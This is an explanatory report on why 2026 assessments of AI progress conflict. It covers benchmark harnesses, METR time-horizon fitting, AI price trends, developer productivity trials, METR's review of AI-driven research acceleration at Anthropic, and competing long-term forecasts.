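ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this accounts for little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

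OpenAI had complained about the older harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

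OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize wants to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI benefits from its recommendation, but it has a point. Human players can remember what they were thinking a move ago, so deleting a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that they didn't have. But a harness that a company designs for its own model makes it harder to compare that model with other companies' models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which is better than publishing only one.

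### A different curve through the same results

METR's note on modelling assumptions refits Claude Opus 4.6's results with eleven alternatives to the standard curve. Estimates from the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the curve has to become shallower to fit, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled, to over two hours.

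To see which curves predict best, METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The table shows what this and two other changes do to the horizon of Opus 4.6. (The second figure is worked back from METR's published adjustments.)

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
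| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The private-task figure is lower almost entirely because it leaves out a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the figure. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the 2025 results. The best models then had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length.

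Task lengths need the correction because human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Some tasks will look very long only because someone overestimated them, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

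All of these figures fall within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. The interval reflects that, but news stories usually quote only the 12-hour figure.

The curve also affects how to interpret a trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so some of the growth that followed may have been less impressive than it looks on the chart, and later growth may have been more impressive.

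METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, changed the tasks again. Newsroom America reports that it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one new task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Longer tasks should help METR measure the strongest models, but they are the hardest to time, and people may disagree about how to mark open-ended tasks.

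### Which months to count

The choice of period can change a result considerably, as AI prices show. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates how fast prices fell for a given level of capability, which he measures with an index built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token (a short piece of text) at a given capability fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%. Starting one month later reduces this to about 35%. Over the last seven months, the price did not fall at all. People could therefore cite the same series to claim that prices are falling fast or that they have stopped falling.

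The price of a completed task is harder to measure, because newer models often use more tokens to do the same job. Zhu claimed in the first version of his paper that this price had stopped falling, but he withdrew the claim in the revised version. He now reports that the natural log of the price rises by 0.79 a year when he estimates prices in overlapping 7-month windows and falls by 0.48 a year when he uses 13-month windows. Taken literally, the price was either more than doubling each year or falling by 38%.

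The window also affects the starting date. Each series can begin only once its first window is full, so the 7-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026. The data aren't good enough to show which way the price moved, so we can't conclude that it rose over one period and fell over the other. Both confidence intervals include zero, and they overlap a lot. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

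### Tests and work

METR's best-known conflicting results are from 2025. In March, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about 50 minutes. In July, it published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, usually Claude 3.7 Sonnet or its predecessor.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers decided at random whether AI could be used for each one. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

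The programmers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After finishing, they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. A task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but by their estimate it took 1 hour 36 minutes. This is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports one such estimate, by some Anthropic staff, that AI made them around 12 times as productive.

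The trial and the time horizon can both be right. AI worked alone in METR's time-horizon tests, whereas the trial measured how much it helped people who already knew their code extremely well and had to meet their projects' standards. METR investigated this difference in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the same kind of project. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. It often lacked documentation and had poor test coverage.

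By 2026 the 19% figure was largely out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits appeared to be 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

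METR didn't trust these estimates, largely because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if a programmer holds back four of the tasks where AI helps, the remaining six show a saving of only 8%. Some programmers also refused to take part, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were poor evidence of how much.

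The original experiment is hard to repeat now because, as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do are less likely to be typical.

### What happens when many people analyse the same data

Psychologists have studied how much results depend on the analyst. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked each team whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

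The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin to almost three times the odds. The median estimate was 31% higher odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. None of the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs or other teams' ratings of their work explained much of the variation.

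Most of the teams found an effect in the same direction, though their estimates varied. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that much of this variation came from the question being vague. Teams could reasonably take it to be about the total difference in red cards or about discrimination by referees, and these call for different control variables. Some of the teams therefore had different estimands, the exact quantities that studies set out to estimate.

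One remedy is to run all the reasonable analyses instead of choosing one, which is called a multiverse analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) reanalysed a published study of women's menstrual cycles and their religious and political attitudes, using every combination of the reasonable ways to classify participants and exclude data. Whether the effects were statistically significant depended heavily on these choices, and readers could not have seen this from the original paper's results.

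METR's note on modelling assumptions includes a small multiverse analysis. After correcting for errors in task lengths, METR calculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 with four different curves, first on all the tasks and then on only the private ones. The eight results range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. This spread is fairly small, and every result is well below the published 12 hours.

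But these eight results aren't independent evidence for a lower figure, because they all use the same human timings and the same correction for task lengths, which is the part of the analysis that METR trusts least. A multiverse analysis can test only the choices that somebody thought to vary. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that it can also mislead by including bad analyses. Analyses belong in the same multiverse only if they estimate the same quantity. Sol's three horizons estimate different quantities, so their average, which is more than 117 hours, doesn't estimate any of them.

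Outsiders have reanalysed METR's results too, since METR publishes much of its data. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work with METR described building a separate Bayesian model of time horizons. It differed from the outside analyst's model, but the statistician had independently chosen the same approach to 80% horizons and thought it was correct. Because they chose it independently, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had run the same code.

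### Hidden choices and mistakes

Most of the disagreements so far have come from choices that a reader might not know about. Others come from mistakes that force someone to withdraw a figure once it is clear how they got it.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, and both results are correct. But many news stories compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, as if the whole difference were due to the new model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had printed this comparison too. On the Standard harness, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous, but smaller than those stories implied.

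The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per token fell by 0.73 a year, which he later corrected to 0.51. The first version included prices for August 2026, which he had taken from live web pages, while all the earlier prices came from archived ones. This change of source made prices appear to fall in August, but the median change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both July and August.

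METR also found a mistake in its time horizons. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR considers it reasonable to leave out the public tasks, yet doing so lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by twice as much. The size of a discrepancy is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has made a mistake.

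## Is AI already speeding up AI research? Why the assessments of 2026 differ

In the autumn of 2026, a reader could learn that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but "not yet by a factor of 2", and that Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. All three figures came from Anthropic or from evaluators working inside it. Whether they conflict matters because, if AI greatly speeds up the development of new AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

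The claim that progress has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it could use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), headcount, lines of code and spending on agents.

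### What doubled at Anthropic

METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the last twelve months of progress would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

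That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and on evidence it can't publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team did not fully agree on this, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

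KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If progress was already speeding up during those months, the rate in October 2025 was above that average, and the increase since then is less than twofold.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make part of the 1.9 an artefact. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide.

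Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd raised this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Anthropic had previously lagged on the Epoch index. Suppose the leading developer gains 14 points every year, and a rival 5 points behind speeds up from 10 points a year to 19. The rival accelerates 1.9-fold and draws level in twelve months, but the best score still rises by 14 points a year. METR's figure for Anthropic is therefore compatible with the steady 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best public models.

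Todd also suggested that the jump at Mythos might have happened because Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute to train it, which would have brought progress forward at a pace the company couldn't sustain. METR had the data to test this kind of explanation over a longer period, and it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is probably the most useful result of METR's access, since outsiders could only guess.

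The public trend also leaves out Anthropic's newest models. The Indian Express reports that METR's data covered three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi thinks that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace.

Including unreleased models is the right way to measure what a company can do, provided the analyst dates older models in the same way. Suppose a developer releases every model four months after training it. If an analyst dates the old models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, the last twelve months will appear to contain sixteen months of progress, and the rate will look a third higher than it was.

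### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR does not think AI can yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

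If Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, the extra progress equals 100% of the old rate. Crediting AI with 80% of that extra, and adding it to the old rate, gives a speed-up of 1.8 times. Another way to calculate the speed-up is to compare the current rate with the rate without AI. That would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the rate by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Both results are below 2, so someone can accept both of METR's central estimates and still claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

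They can't be confident of it, though. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were threefold. In that case, the same calculations would give 2.6 and 2.1, so AI alone would have more than doubled the pace.

The 1.9 describes the whole year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the acceleration in October 2026, so applying the 80% to the 1.9, which gives about 1.7, mixes two periods. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If AI's share averaged 50% over the year, AI would account for a rate of 1.45 times the old one, even if its share had reached 80% by the end.

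The share is also much harder to establish than the acceleration. METR can compare the scores of old and new models, but nobody has observed what Anthropic would have achieved in 2026 without AI. Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have other causes, such as a larger staff, good ideas that owed nothing to AI, or an unusually slow period beforehand. METR lists such factors among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

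### Why the staff's estimates are so much higher

The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Employees were describing their work with the most capable internal model, and their estimate was double what staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

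Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, we could infer little from it about the company's overall pace. Suppose staff used to spend half of a project waiting for experiments and training runs, which AI does not shorten, and now do the other half 12 times as fast. The project takes 54% as long as before, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. If waiting took up 80% of the original time, the project would be only 1.2 times as fast, and if it took up a quarter, 3.2 times. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, as METR says, but also with many other answers.

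The parts of a job that AI does badly matter for the same reason. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Getting even better at monitoring will not help much on a project held up by that code.

The amount of code produced is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models this means a researcher's output has more than doubled, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, however, the eightfold increase is only fourfold. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

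In May, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be too hard to study. Its main worry was that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The programmers in its 2025 trial, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### What Anthropic told the public

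METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

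Anthropic's August report was less open to this objection, but METR had a different one. Brinsa compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

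Anthropic's public wording was compatible with 1.97, but few readers would guess from it that the company's own estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought the figure might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and this is hard to dispute. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

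In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it disagrees about how close those models were to Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Anthropic's later figures are easier to reconcile with METR's. Zvi gives two of them from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a model. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR explained its higher figure of 1.9 by saying it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is therefore mostly due to METR's more recent data. Both figures are also well inside METR's confidence interval.

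### Different companies and different baselines

OpenAI's figures can't confirm or refute a doubling at Anthropic. OpenAI's November report gives a rate of 16.4 index points a year, against Epoch AI's 14. The first is 1.17 times the second, but that ratio doesn't measure acceleration, which would require dividing the current rate by an earlier one for the same series of models. In OpenAI's figures for research tasks, the share that agents finished unaided rose a lot between March and October, but two readings can't show whether the improvement is speeding up.

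Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) does look for changes of pace across the whole field. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

This does not necessarily support METR, because the baselines are different. Reasoning models first appeared six months into METR's baseline period, so METR's "old" rate already includes much of the gain from them. Epoch AI could be right that progress sped up when these models arrived, whether or not Anthropic sped up again a year later.

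Naam's evidence of a widening gap between the Epoch index and real work comes from Google and OpenAI. He did not study Anthropic. Also, agents with low ability can still be improving quickly. The table shows how the main assessments differ.

| Assessor | Company | What it measures | Compared with | Unreleased models | What outsiders can check | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November | Anthropic | Growth in index scores, and AI's share of the acceleration | March 2024 to October 2025 | Yes | Main results, but little of the best evidence | Needs access to AI companies |
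| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | How far AI speeds up its research | Its pace before AI helped much | Models as of mid-July | Public version of the report | Planned share sale; its own safety rules |
| OpenAI, November | OpenAI | Index points a year; research tasks that agents finish | March 2026, for the tasks | Agents in use at OpenAI | Summary figures | Sells AI agents |
| Epoch AI | All leading developers | Growth in the best public scores | Earlier years | Few, if any | Scores and method | Google DeepMind funded its methods paper |
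| Naam | Google and OpenAI | Length of real tasks that agents handle | Horizons implied by the Epoch index | Agents in use at both companies | Calculations from company figures | Has argued publicly against fast forecasts |

### What remains in dispute

Some disagreement remains after this matching, most importantly over whether faster growth on benchmarks means equally fast growth in useful ability. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. If Naam is right that the gap between performance on benchmarks and performance at work is widening, the doubling at Anthropic overstates the change that matters to most people.

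METR also sees a reason to expect the opposite. Growth on AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Naam and METR could both be right if they mean different kinds of impact. For example, agents might still fail most long research tasks while becoming much more valuable to people who use them for short ones. But benchmarks can't both overstate and understate how quickly agents' success at a given set of real jobs is rising. METR's public figures don't settle which is happening, because they are mostly benchmark scores. A record of how agents perform on the same kinds of research tasks at Anthropic over two or three years would be more informative, particularly if someone other than the agents' users chose which tasks to include.

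Another dispute is whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she has not seen the unredacted report.

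Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than more compute or other inputs. AI alone does not have to double the pace, so the earlier calculations of 1.7 and 1.8 don't show that Anthropic is below the threshold.

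Cotra's case is strong on the second condition, since METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and has ruled out faster growth in training compute. It is weaker on the first because METR compared the current rate with an average, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.7-fold acceleration by Anthropic's. METR suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, but METR is confident enough to give a figure only for well-specified tasks.

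However, the policy counts progress that Anthropic *expects*, and METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. A company that is already close to a doubling and expects to go faster would meet the condition on a natural reading. Anthropic's internal forecasts would help settle this, but METR could not publish the details.

### What is hidden evidence worth?

Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR says it shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi quotes METR as saying it submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists some of what the public can't see, including key intermediate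 measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions matter more for some conclusions than others. A reader can compare the 1.9 figure with the trend in Anthropic's public models and with the alternative analyses. The claim about bottlenecks is much harder to assess. METR's understanding of them changed several times during the assessment as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Outsiders can't see that information, so they have to rely mostly on METR's reputation.

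Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of its safety work, gave a longer defence, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

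The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable. If a technique has doubled the pace of research at one company, publishing it could well speed up research at others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the public can't tell which redactions safety alone would have justified.

Evidence that is not public can still be worth something, but its value depends partly on whether the people who saw it were free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR has some record of reaching such conclusions. It also had access to non-public material for its May review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but METR still found the company's case inadequate. In November it accused Anthropic of understating the acceleration in public.

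Zvi recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's report of a large effect is also more persuasive because it contradicted the team's expectations. The team may have overcorrected after the surprise, though, and a reader can't check whether it did.

METR has ties to the companies it assesses. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

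These ties give METR a reason to please Anthropic, but it isn't obvious which answer would please it. Rapid progress may attract investors to the share sale, but it may also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and embarrass its chief executive, who called in September for the industry to slow down. The usual suspicion that an evaluator will tell a company what it wants to hear is therefore hard to apply to the 1.9 figure.

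A more serious concern is that METR depended on Anthropic for its data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR praised their expertise and could hardly have done the work without such people, but a mistake in their data could have directly affected its estimate.

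McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this adds only a little support because he and METR relied on much of the same information. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report could help with the dispute about the threshold, especially if Anthropic explains which earlier rate it uses as the baseline, but it would not be an independent check on METR.

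A second team of evaluators with the same access would be a better check. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is to keep the details from its competitors, but people who agree not to publish them could still read the full report. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let legislators see the evidence even if the public could not. A second team would add the most if it chose its own method before seeing METR's results and could inspect Anthropic's original records rather than the data that the company's researchers had prepared for METR.

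## Why do experts forecast different futures from the same evidence?

Even if everyone could read METR's full report on Anthropic, some readers would expect superintelligence within a few years and others would expect decades of ordinary progress. Neither group would necessarily be reasoning badly.

Suppose one person thinks it 10% likely that AI will soon transform the economy, and another thinks it 50% likely. They then see a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each should multiply their odds by three. The first person's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%, and the second person's go from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%. They agree about the evidence and both raise their estimates, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 50 percentage points.

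More evidence of this kind would bring their estimates closer. After three more independent results of the same strength, the sceptic is at 90% and the other person at about 99%. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people who keep seeing the same evidence will eventually make nearly the same predictions, as long as neither starts by completely ruling out something the other considers possible.

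But this works only if they agree about what the evidence indicates. Suppose the person at 50% thinks that such results are equally likely whether or not AI is about to transform the economy. That person will stay at 50% however many results come in, while the original sceptic climbs past 90%. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* that even people who are only slightly unsure how to read the evidence, but unsure in different ways, may remain far apart after seeing an unlimited amount of it.

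### Two accounts of the next decade

In April 2025, two small teams published long accounts of where AI was heading. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, which trains AI to do AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's agents let it improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without them, and by January 2027, three times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would roughly double the overall pace. During 2027, the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything.

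The title of *AI 2027* has misled people about the forecast. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but they thought the real date would more likely than not be later. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still have a median of 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved somewhat later by the time they published. He also says that a vaguer story is more likely to come true but gives readers less to argue with.

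The rival account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In his slides for the essay, Narayanan describes four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of a method, such as the language model; the development of products that use it; the early use of those products; and the later adaptation to them. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, he and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks.

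Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that the effects of AI will be gradual *even if* capabilities keep improving rapidly. People often assume that they expect capabilities to stop improving, and interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which they thought was strange. In their view, news about capabilities is equally likely whether their forecast is right or wrong, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to the forecast.

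### Where the two accounts part

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within about 2 to 10 years of 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they call this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Both teams expect the share of AI research done by AI to rise gradually, but they disagree about whether the gains will compound.

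Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency needs more work than the last, and the pace of progress depends heavily on how much more. In a simplified case, suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and ten take under four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months, the third takes almost 19, and ten take about 33 years. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so people have to infer this multiple from research done mostly by humans.

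Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the self-improvement loop is close. They argue that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected others, as they neglected neural networks for decades, so more research may not bring proportionally more progress. But their main argument is that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so self-improvement would not remove them. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because each improvement required driving in real traffic, and safety limited how fast companies could expand that driving.

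The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It sees the long development of self-driving cars as a sign that current AI learns inefficiently from data, which better AI could fix. This is a good reply about learning to drive, but a weaker one about proving that a car is safe. To show with reasonable confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs to observe a few hundred million miles of driving, however quickly the software learned. But many valuable uses of AI, including most AI research, do not need such proof.

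The teams also disagree about how fast people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find that most prediction tools in hospitals and courts still use decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project answers that adoption now depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

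Both teams can accept all of these figures. They discuss the same survey, which found in August 2024 that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the low share of hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

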